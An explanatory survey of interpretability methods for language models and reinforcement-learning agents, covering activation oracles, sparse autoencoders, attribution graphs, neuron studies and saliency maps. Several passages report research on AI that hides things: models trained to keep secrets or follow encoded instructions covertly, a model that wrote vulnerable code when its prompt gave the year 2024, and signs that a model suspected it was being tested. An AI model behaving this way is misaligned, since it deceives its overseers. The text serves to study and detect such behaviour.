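A list of tokens shows little about how the concepts relate. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun et al., 2024) uses activation patching to have a language model put an activation into words. The researcher patches the activation into the question mark at the end of a second prompt, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". This prompt sets up a pattern of repetition, so the model should continue with whatever the activation represents. With a different second prompt, the researcher can ask for something else,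 such as the largest city of the country the activation represents.

Patchscopes needs no training, but the model was not trained to interpret activations from another prompt, and its output can be garbled. *LatentQA*, which Pan and colleagues introduced later the same year, trains a model to answer questions about activations. Each training example consists of activations, a question and an answer. In one example, the activations come from a prompt telling an assistant to evoke "a brief sense of triumphant hubris". The question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer describes a tone of self-assured victory. Another language model writes the prompts, questions and answers, so researchers can easily produce many examples.

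### Training and questioning an oracle

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) extended this training to more tasks. They trained a copy of the model they wanted to study, which they called the oracle, on about a million examples. Some were LatentQA's questions about an assistant's instructions. Others were yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing classification tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. In the remaining 600,000 or so, the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the activations. These examples can be made from ordinary text. Training took 10 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 for one with 70 billion.

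To question the oracle about three activations from layer 18, a researcher writes a prompt like "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The question marks are placeholders. After the oracle's second layer, the researcher adds one activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ at each placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

For example, if $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $v = (0, 20)$, then $h' = (3, 4) + 5 \times (0, 1) = (3, 9)$. The rescaling lets the same oracle read activations of very different sizes, including differences between two activations.

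Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. One group of models played a guessing game, giving hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that didn't contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On another test, where a model secretly followed an encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%. On one of the three kinds of secret, getting the model to complete a sentence like "The secret is…" worked better than the oracle.

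They also trained models on invented facts about 100 fictional people, then gave each model's oracle the activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. The oracles for three open models correctly named details such as the person's favourite food or sport about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. The models could answer more than 80% of such questions, so the oracles recovered only a small part of what the models had learned.

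An oracle can also help show what fine-tuning has changed. The researcher runs the original model and the fine-tuned one on the same prompt, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and gives the oracle the differences. Karvonen and colleagues did this with six models trained to give bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports. They asked the oracle only "Can you describe what is happening in this text?", and another language model used its answer to guess what the training had been about. The average score was 2 out of 5, the score for naming the right subject. A specialised method did equally well, but it needed about 100 trial runs per task to tune its steering strength. Higher scores required noticing that something was wrong with the model, which may not have been possible because most of these models behaved normally on other subjects.

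### Did the answer come from the activation?

A correct answer doesn't show that the oracle found it in the activation. Activations contain a lot of information about the surrounding text, so the oracle may reconstruct that text and answer from it, which researchers call *text inversion*. It may also answer from facts it learned in training. If the activation comes from a sentence about the United States and the question is about the country's currency, any language model that recognises the country can answer "dollar".

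*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by giving the reader the text instead of the activations. On six sets of factual questions used in earlier work, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 64% from the text alone. With activations, LatentQA also averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%, even though Patchscopes got credit if the answer appeared in any of its outputs, one for each layer that received the activation. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations. Answers based on the reconstruction alone were about as accurate as LatentQA's on most of the question sets.

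Li and colleagues also invented the test with fictional people that Karvonen and colleagues later adapted. When a person's country fitted their name, LatentQA named the country correctly 72% of the time. After Li and colleagues shuffled the facts among the people and trained the model on the new versions, this fell to 3%, so LatentQA had mostly been inferring the country from the name. It scored zero with invented countries and foods, although that is a hard test because the words it had to produce were new to it.

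The result of the reverse experiment is harder to explain away. Li and colleagues taught the invented facts to the reader but not to the model it was reading. A faithful reader should have found none of these facts in the model, but this one gave the invented answers between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the question. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, because the reader had learned at most ten possible answers to each question.

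The secret-word results are better evidence for activation oracles, because the word was in neither the prompt nor the oracle's training. But *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports much weaker results on tasks closer to practical safety work. In one test, a model worked on problems that either contained all the necessary information or lacked some of it. The researchers gave the oracle activations only from phrases that appeared in both cases, such as "That means we only need to", so the wording could not show whether information was missing. The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of 54 pairs and never identified the missing information.

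In another test, researchers asked the oracle why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific, and about half of those remained after the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text. They then edited the earlier reasoning so that the model changed course for a different reason, without changing the tokens the oracle read. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it was repeating a keyword from just before those tokens.

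Chinese models sometimes withhold information about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, and an oracle trained from such a model had seemed able to reveal it. But when the researchers ran the oracle without any activations, it revealed *more*, apparently because its training had weakened its own censorship. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends making this check standard, together with tasks that text inversion can't solve. The oracles were still sometimes useful. When the researchers steered a model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text.

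*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) argues that some of the poor results came from how the oracles were scored. Oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "no" to everything, but they give "yes" a higher probability when it is correct. On one sycophancy test, an oracle's accuracy was 50% while its AUROC was 0.83. Scoring can't be the whole explanation, since Jakkli and colleagues had also reported an AUROC for sycophancy, of only 0.60.

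Bauer and colleagues also changed the training questions. Another language model split the studied model's written reasoning in two and wrote questions about the second half that were hard to answer from the text of the first half. This change alone raised the score on their tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance level. Giving the oracle activations from five neighbouring layers, along with some smaller changes, raised it to 0.435. The improved oracles still often make things up, and in many cases a researcher could learn as much by reading the model's written reasoning.

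### When nobody knows the right answer

The tests so far have known answers, but an oracle would be most useful for questions that nobody can answer another way. One precaution is to ask the same question ten times and keep the answer only if at least eight replies agree. When Bauer and colleagues did this on the secret-word game, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer. But agreement doesn't rule out a consistent bias. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle to predict the results of arithmetic problems, it kept answering 10 and 12, whatever the problem.

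Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built a check into the training. One copy of the model describes an activation in words. A second copy sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training both to reduce the error

$$\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the description and $\hat h(z)$ the rebuilt activation, requires no labelled answers. The finished pairs explained 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

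A description can score well even if some of its details are false. One description said that a text on Korean history mentioned a particular chronicle, but the text didn't. On average, deleting true claims damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking any single claim. The score also doesn't rule out text inversion. The pairs already explained 30% to 40% of the variation after training only on summaries of the text, which another model had written without seeing any activations.

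Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested some descriptions by intervening. Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. About half the time, the model ended the line with something like "mouse" or "house". So, at least in this case, the description reflected something that affects the output.

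Claims about what a model believes are harder to check. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations sometimes suggested that it suspected it was being tested, even when it wrote nothing about this. Such descriptions were more common in safety tests than in real use, and became rarer when the researchers made the tests more realistic. Real suspicion would explain this pattern, but so would a reader that merely recognised test-like text. Steering the model towards suspicion avoids changing the prompt, but the added vector can change the description directly, just as it can raise a probe's score.

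Researchers had a better way to check the descriptions when an early version of Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated reply, searched the training data and found such examples. Few claims about a model's beliefs lead to a prediction that researchers can look up this way, and there is still no general way to check the rest.

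## Can features be found without naming them first?

Training a probe requires choosing a feature in advance, and few researchers would have thought to choose "the year is 2024" for the model that wrote vulnerable code whenever its prompt gave that year. Looking for unexpected behaviour like this requires a method that finds features before anyone names them. The best-known such method is the *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE.

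Interest in SAEs grew after *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand. If superposition spreads features across many neurons, researchers need another way to recover the features' directions. Barez and colleagues point out that SAEs build on decades of work on sparse coding, and by mid-2024 researchers were applying SAEs to models with billions of parameters.

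### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE treats each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list, called the dictionary. An *encoder* computes how strongly each dictionary entry is present in the activation $h$, and a *decoder* rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d.$$

Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one entry, and the matching number in $f$ is its strength. The dictionary is much longer than the activation. The public SAEs for Gemma-2-9B, whose residual stream has 3,584 dimensions, have between about 16,000 and a million entries. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

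$$\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises using many entries or using them strongly. The columns of $W_d$ have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the second term by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

Suppose the activations have two dimensions and the dictionary has three entries: (1, 0) for French, (0.6, 0.8) for legal text and (0, −1) for computer code. The encoder's rows are (1, −0.75), (0, 1.25) and (0, −1), and all offsets are zero. For the activation (5, 4), the encoder computes

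$$5 - 0.75 \times 4 = 2, \qquad 1.25 \times 4 = 5, \qquad -4,$$

and ReLU turns the −4 into 0. The decoder then gives

$$2 \times (1, 0) + 5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (5, 4),$$

so two entries rebuild the activation exactly. The text is strongly legal and somewhat French.

The plain axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) could also rebuild this activation, with strengths 5 and 4. The strengths would add up to 9 instead of 7, so the penalty favours the first dictionary. Without the penalty, the loss would be the same for both. Researchers hope that the directions that describe a model's activations with the smallest total strength are also the ones the model uses, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

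The penalty makes the SAE underestimate every feature a little. If one entry should have strength $a$, the loss $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ is smallest at $f = a - \lambda/2$. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues reduced this bias in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* by separating the decision about which entries are active from the estimate of their strengths. Another popular design drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest entries.

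### Naming the features

A trained SAE returns features as numbered directions without names. To label one, researchers gather the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or a language model describes what the passages have in common. Researchers often check the description by giving it to another language model and having that model predict where the feature will be active in new text.

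Researchers can also use steering to check a feature's causal role. In 2024, Anthropic found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers increased its activation far beyond the usual range, the model described itself as the bridge.

Labels based on a feature's strongest examples tend to sound more precise than the feature is. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a feature labelled "God" that might also respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection to God. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a 2025 research update from Google DeepMind, reported that weak activations often don't seem interpretable. They also criticised the usual practice of averaging scores over randomly chosen features. This average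 gives equal weight to a feature active on every tenth token and one active on one token in a million, so a dictionary can score well even if its most frequently active features make little sense.

### Known faults

Some dictionary entries are *dead*, meaning they are never active. They waste computation but don't mislead anyone. In the largest SAE Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, about 65% of the 34 million features were dead over a sample of ten million tokens.

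A feature in a small dictionary often *splits* into several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. Anthropic found that one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three. One responded more to letters, another more to digits, and the third to base64 that encoded ordinary text. All of these are reasonable features, so the number of features a model is said to have depends partly on how many dictionary entries the researcher allowed.

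*Absorption* produces labels that are wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Chanin and colleagues described it in a 2024 study of features for a word's first letter. A feature might be active on nearly every word beginning with "s" but not on "short", because the entry for "short" now also represents its first letter. An auditor relying on the "begins with s" feature would get no warning about such exceptions. The sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose "begins with s" and "the word short" are directions at right angles, each with strength 1. Using two entries gives a penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$, while using a single entry pointing halfway between them gives a penalty of only $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. Smith and colleagues report that *Matryoshka SAEs*, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, have substantially reduced the problem.

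Dictionaries also differ between training runs. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. In SAEs with about 131,000 entries, only around 30% of the features were shared between runs. The unshared features weren't necessarily meaningless, but a researcher who trained only one SAE couldn't have told which features a second run would find again.

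The true features of a real model are unknown, so a dictionary can't be checked against them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested SAEs on synthetic data with known features, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of them. Synthetic data may be harder or easier than real data, but it's hard to see this as a good result. Common quality measures can also overstate how well SAEs work, since SAEs trained on networks with random weights can score well on them too.

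### From features to circuits

Even a perfect dictionary would only list what is present at one point in the model. To explain a computation, researchers also have to know how features produce other features, and the feed-forward blocks are in the way because each one mixes thousands of neurons. A *transcoder* replaces such a block. It has the same form as an SAE, but it takes the block's input and learns to predict the block's *output*:

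$$\text{MLP}(h) \approx W_d\,\text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e) + b_d.$$

Only a few features are active at once, so a researcher can follow which ones read from the residual stream and what they write back.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built on this in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). In their *cross-layer transcoder*, a feature reads from the stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of the feed-forward blocks at that layer and every later layer. This shortens the paths, because a feature that persists through ten layers no longer has to appear ten times. They trained one with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

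An *attribution graph* then describes the computation for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the candidate outputs, and each edge is the direct contribution of one node to another. To calculate these contributions, the researchers hold the attention patterns and the layer-normalisation factors at the values they had on that prompt. Everything between two features is then linear. If a source feature has activation $f_s$, writes along $d_s$ and feeds a target that reads along $w_t$, its direct contribution at the same token is

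$$f_s\,(w_t^\top d_s).$$

Haiku completes the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Suppose a "Texas" feature has activation 3 and writes along (1, 0), and a feature that promotes "Austin" reads along (2, 1). The dot product of these directions is 2, so the "Texas" feature contributes $3 \times 2 = 6$. If the only other contribution is −1, the "Austin" feature receives 5 before any offset. Contributions between different tokens also pass through the attention heads, but they are still linear when the attention patterns are fixed.

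A full graph can have thousands of nodes. Pruning ranks them by their influence on the output, including influence through other nodes, and discards the weakest. Ameisen and colleagues could typically remove about nine-tenths of the nodes while losing about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explained. They then grouped similar features by hand, which makes the graph readable, but the labels may reflect what the researchers hope to find.

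The graph describes the replacement model, so it still needs to be tested against the original. The usual test is to suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and see whether the downstream features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

The best-known graph comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues published alongside the method. They gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". (The couplet about "grab it" in the work on natural language autoencoders revisits this example with a newer model.)

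The graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" fed into the features for both words, and the "rabbit" features contributed to earlier words in the line as well as to the last. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model to do something like writing most of the line without a plan and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, which is possible for a model that predicts one token at a time.

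The results of the interventions were consistent with the graph. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they put in "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. The second result is more convincing because suppressing a feature for "rabbit" might only have made that word unavailable, whereas the model had to write a different line to arrive naturally at "green". So Haiku chose the line's last word in advance, at least in cases like this one. This is short-range planning, and it doesn't show that the model compared complete lines before choosing.

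The graphs leave out a lot. In an 18-layer test model, the best replacement model made entirely from transcoders picked the same next token as the original only about half the time. Attribution graphs correct for this mismatch by adding *error nodes*, which supply whatever the transcoders failed to rebuild. The totals are then exactly right on the prompt, but nobody knows what the error nodes contain. And because the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph can show what a head carried from one word to another but not why it attended there. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are drawn from those successes. Even for those prompts, the graphs captured only a fraction of the mechanism.

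### SAEs against plain probes

If SAEs find the concepts a model uses, they should make other tasks easier. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on probing. To build an SAE probe, they passed the last token's activation through the encoder, kept the 16 or 128 features that differed most, on average, between positive and negative examples, and fitted logistic regression to those features. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline had run on the front page or whether a place was in Manhattan, and used them to compare SAE probes with five ordinary methods, ranging from logistic regression to small neural networks.

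With so many SAEs to choose from, some SAE probe will beat the other methods on almost any dataset by luck. So Kantamneni and colleagues picked the method with the best validation score for each dataset, and tested whether adding SAE probes to the options improved the final test score. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test AUROC.

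That was not very surprising, because a plain probe needs little help when it has enough data. SAE probes also brought no gain on average with as few as two training examples, or with classes as uneven as 5% to 95%, even though the practitioner chose them for up to 40 datasets. SAEs had been expected to help with such poor data. When the researchers flipped some of the training labels at random, an SAE probe did no better than logistic regression. SAE probes were often worse under the eight distribution shifts tested, which included translating the text and replacing historical figures with cartoon characters.

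Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind had chosen a distribution shift for the same reason. They expected a probe with only a few features to ignore accidental patterns that an ordinary probe might learn. Their probes had to detect harmful requests hidden by jailbreaks that weren't in the training data. Some harmless test prompts quoted a harmful request but only asked the model to repeat it in capitals.

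Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, including on the new jailbreaks. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. About 20 features could, and they worked on new examples of the same kind but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear probe on the activations rebuilt by the SAE, and it too did significantly worse than a probe on the originals. So the SAE had discarded information about harmful intent, which helps explain the failure, and selecting its features more cleverly couldn't have fixed that. It's also possible that the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the linear probe succeeded by combining many small clues. The team decided to make fundamental SAE research a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in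 SAEs.

The main reply is that these tests measure SAEs on the wrong task. Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in 2025 that SAEs are useful for discovering unknown concepts rather than acting on known ones. Anyone who can label harmful requests is better off training a probe on the labels. An SAE can help before that, when nobody knows which labels to collect. Smith and colleagues had an example in their own work, where SAE features revealed that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences, which probably improved the plain probes as well.

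This reply is reasonable, but discovery methods also need baselines. Kantamneni and colleagues were impressed by how SAEs exposed faulty labels and accidental patterns in their datasets, until they got similar results from simpler methods. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they say that SAEs repeatedly looked promising, but the improvement disappeared when they looked harder for a strong baseline. Discovery is harder to score than detection, so it could take longer to notice that an SAE is no better than a simpler method.

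### The return to neurons

An SAE is a second network trained to imitate the first, and it introduces its own errors. Neurons are part of the model, so studying them avoids those errors if their behaviour is simple enough to understand. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE features do. They used this to trace circuits between neurons without a transcoder.

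Cammarata estimated from preliminary audits that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, while 2% to 4% remained unexplained. The audits relied on judging what the texts that activate a neuron have in common, and the result depends on how weak an activation still counts. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata counts offshoots like these as part of one job and argues that they arise as a neuron grows during training. Another neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

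Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI interpreted only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. In a new random sample of 500 neurons from that model, about 70% had one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Better tools must explain part of the increase, but the standard for success also changed. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi warns against treating the rise from 1.7% to 90% as a like-for-like improvement.

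Tigges and colleagues used tests that depend less on anyone's idea of what counts as a single job for a neuron. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, a language model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since almost any description of a neuron that responds to Colorado would separate passages about Colorado from random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired. Agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens. Still, the team reports that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

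Part of this tidiness may come from the type of model. The tested model is a *mixture of experts*, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons. In two other models of this type, inneratom-ai found that much of the neurons' apparent selectivity arose because the router had already sorted the tokens. The sparsity test also left a group of always-active neurons untouched. Counting them raises the share of active neurons kept from about 8% to 18%.

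The Anthropic study by Shone and Dunlap measured neurons' outputs instead. Whenever a neuron is active, it adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. The researchers read these vectors with the Jacobian lens, then checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" when the text is about either the author of the fourth Gospel or the password-cracking program John the Ripper. An automatic description of the neuron's inputs doesn't include the name.

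Their finding that two unrelated concepts are added at once in at most about 1% of cases measures something different from Cammarata's 90%, as this neuron shows. Software and scripture are unrelated inputs, but the neuron's output is the same for both. Shone and Dunlap also found that outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts are usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represent related concepts. All of this depends on the Jacobian lens reading the vectors correctly. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that noisy positions can corrupt the average the lens uses, and they have released an improved version.

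In practical tests, neurons, like SAEs, seem more useful for discovery than for detection. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons to detect harmful text without training on labelled examples. The neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did worse than trained classifiers. They also steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models.

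According to Hindustan Times, Neel Nanda objects that understanding some of what a neuron does can't guarantee a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects might do something quite different when a neuron for socks is also active.

### Is there one correct set of features?

Much of this work assumes that a model has a definite list of features and that a good enough method would find it. Feature splitting and the differences between training runs are evidence against that assumption, although they could also be faults of current SAEs. Smith and colleagues doubt that a set of "true concepts" exists.

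Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues that the features a model computes with needn't form a dictionary for its activations. Suppose a model represents "large" as (1, 0), "grey" as (0, 1) and "elephant" as (1, 1). A text about an elephant produces the activation (1, 1), and later layers might use any of the three features. A correct list of what the model represents should include all three, but their directions add up to (2, 2), twice the real activation. An SAE therefore has to leave something out, and the sparsity penalty favors "elephant" alone, so training a better SAE with the same loss wouldn't help.

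Studying neurons avoids this problem because nobody has to choose a dictionary. But being a real part of the network doesn't make a neuron the best unit for explaining what the network does, just as a transistor isn't the best unit for explaining a spreadsheet.

A low prediction error doesn't settle the question either. Bushnaq points out that destroying 95% of GPT-4's circuits might change its output less than the same damage to GPT-2, because the remaining 5% could still handle many common predictions. Similarly, a feature set can score well by preserving a large model's typical output while omitting the rare behaviour an auditor is looking for.

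## What do attribution maps show about a reinforcement-learning agent?

A reinforcement-learning agent affects its later inputs through its actions, unlike a language model that predicts the next token of a fixed text. To explain the decisions of agents that play from images, researchers have usually used *attribution*, which divides the credit for an output among parts of the input or among activations inside the network.

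### How agents differ from other networks

A reinforcement-learning agent's actions affect what data it trains on, whereas an image classifier gets the same photographs however it labels them. For example, an agent that always turns left rarely sees what is on the right. An agent's actions also form sequences, and one action may make sense only because of later ones. In the game Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, strong agents often dig a tunnel at one edge. The first few bricks bring no special reward, but once the ball gets through, it bounces around above the wall and scores quickly, so an explanation of the tunnel has to cover many frames.

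Many agents also have two outputs, an *actor* that gives the policy and a *critic* that gives the value function. The two often share every layer but the last. The critic helps with training but doesn't directly choose actions, so a feature in the network may affect the value estimate without affecting the agent's actions.

Nanda guesses that reinforcement learning leaves "vestigial organs" in the network, circuits that were useful early in training but that the finished agent no longer needs. Nanda suggests training a second network to copy the finished agent's outputs. The copy would not go through those early stages, so its circuits might be cleaner, and researchers could look for the same circuits in the original.

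### Saliency maps

A *saliency map* is a heat map laid over the input, brightest where the input matters most to a chosen output. The simplest kind uses gradients. The derivative $\partial f/\partial x_i$ measures how much a tiny change in pixel $x_i$ would change the output $f$. These maps are quick to compute, but they are often hard to read, and the changes they describe may produce an image that could never appear in the game.

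Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred small patches of the screen instead. Let $I$ be the current frame, $A$ a blurred copy of it, and $M$ a mask that is largest at the centre of the patch and fades towards 0 around it. The altered frame is

$$I' = I \odot (1-M) + A \odot M,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. If $u(I)$ is the list of logits for the possible actions, the patch's score is

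$$S = \tfrac12\,\lVert u(I) - u(I')\rVert^2.$$

Suppose the logits for up, down and stay are (3, 1, 0), and blurring the ball changes them to (1, 2, 0). The score is ½(4 + 1 + 0) = 2.5. Repeating this at every fifth pixel in each direction gives a map for the actor, and using the value estimate instead of the logits gives one for the critic.

To check the method, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents on frames with a few added pixels that indicated an expert's most likely move. Control agents got random values in those pixels. The two groups looked the same in play, but the maps showed that only the agents trained with hints relied on the added pixels. Of 31 students who watched both kinds of agent play Breakout, 35.5% picked the control agent as the more robust one from the video alone, and 58.1% did so after also seeing the maps.

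In this test the researchers already knew the right answer, but they had no such check for their interpretations of ordinary agents. Their agent for Pong, a table-tennis game, won over 95% of the time, often with a shot the computer opponent couldn't return. While the agent lined up this shot, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else, not even the ball. Greydanus and colleagues inferred that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent by repeating a precise series of moves. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by changing the opponent.

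### Crediting features inside the network

In 2020, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues applied attribution to a hidden layer of an agent that played CoinRun. In this game, a character runs and jumps past buzzsaws, enemies and lava to reach a coin at the end of a randomly generated level. The agent had five convolutional layers and no memory, and trained for about two billion steps. Since the coin is the only reward, the agent's value function estimates the chance of finishing the level, slightly discounted for time.

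Let $a$ be the activations of the hidden layer and $F(a)$ the value that the rest of the network computes from them. Multiplying each activation by its gradient would be a simple way to give it credit, but this fails when an effect has levelled off. Suppose one activation detects coins, and the value is

$$F(a) = 0.5 + 0.4\min(a, 1).$$

At $a = 2$ a small change in $a$ has no effect, so the gradient is 0 and the coin gets no credit, although it raised the value from 0.5 to 0.9. The researchers used *integrated gradients*, which average the gradient along a straight path from zero to the actual activations:

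$$\text{attribution} = a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, the gradient is 0.4 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.2. The coin's attribution is therefore 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, which is the whole increase. In general, the attributions add up to $F(a) - F(0)$.

This gives a number for every channel at every location, which is still too much to look at. The researchers collected attributions from a few thousand frames in a table, with a row for each location in each frame and a column for each of the layer's 32 channels. Attributions can be negative, so they first put the positive and negative parts in separate rows. They then used *non-negative matrix factorisation*, which approximates a table $X$ as a product $WH$ of two smaller tables without negative entries. Each row of $H$ is a recurring combination of channels, and $W$ records how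 strongly each combination appears at each location. Most of the combinations were close to single channels.

The researchers labeled each combination by looking at the patches of screen that activated it most strongly. They found detectors for coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left, among others. Only the third convolutional layer was easy to interpret this way.

The agent failed about one level in 200, and the maps helped explain individual failures. In one, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw and hid it while the agent was in the air. With no memory of the buzzsaw, the agent drifted too far right and hit it. The researchers also found moments when the value jumped for no good reason. It once rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin detector. The researchers picked these cases by hand, so the cases don't show how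 often the method works.

### Blinding the agent

The edits were a stricter test. If a direction $v$ in the hidden layer really detects buzzsaws, removing it should make the agent run into buzzsaws and leave its other abilities alone. The researchers changed the next layer's weights so that, in effect, it read

$$a' = a - \frac{v^\top a}{v^\top v}\,v$$

in place of $a$. With $v = (1, 0)$, the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). This is an ablation of one direction at every location. They tested each agent on 10,000 levels and counted the percentage lost to each obstacle:

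| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Left-moving-enemy direction removed | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

One edit raised deaths from buzzsaws about 34-fold and made nothing else worse. The other edit also raised deaths from enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn round. These results are much stronger evidence than the maps alone, because the researchers predicted a specific failure and then caused it.

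The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible on the screen, the original agent lost 32.20% of levels to them. The edit produced only about 40% of that increase in levels lost to buzzsaws, so the agent must have had other ways of detecting them that the maps had missed.

The attributions were also sometimes odd, with the buzzsaw detector getting positive credit at one location and negative credit right next to it. The researchers' best guess is that correlated features cause this. Every level ends with both a coin and a long wall, so a network that should raise its estimate by 2% at the end of a level could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. The two networks would behave almost identically in training, but an attribution map of the second would make walls look harmful.

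### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues couldn't find interpretable features unless they trained the agent on many different levels. They proposed that a network forms interpretable features of a given kind, such as object detectors, only when its training data vary enough in that respect, and that enough variety will usually produce them. Consistent with this, CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the layer they could interpret detected objects. The game has few visual patterns and only a few simple rules, and the earlier and later layers were hard to interpret.

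Their explanation is that an agent with little variety in training can memorise instead of learning general features. The value function of an agent trained on 100 levels rose smoothly during each level, as if the agent had memorised how many steps were left. Its features also responded to irrelevant background objects.

To measure the effect, they chose seven different numbers of training levels and trained two agents for each. Two researchers then rated each agent's features without being told how many levels it had trained on. The table gives averages over the agents and raters.

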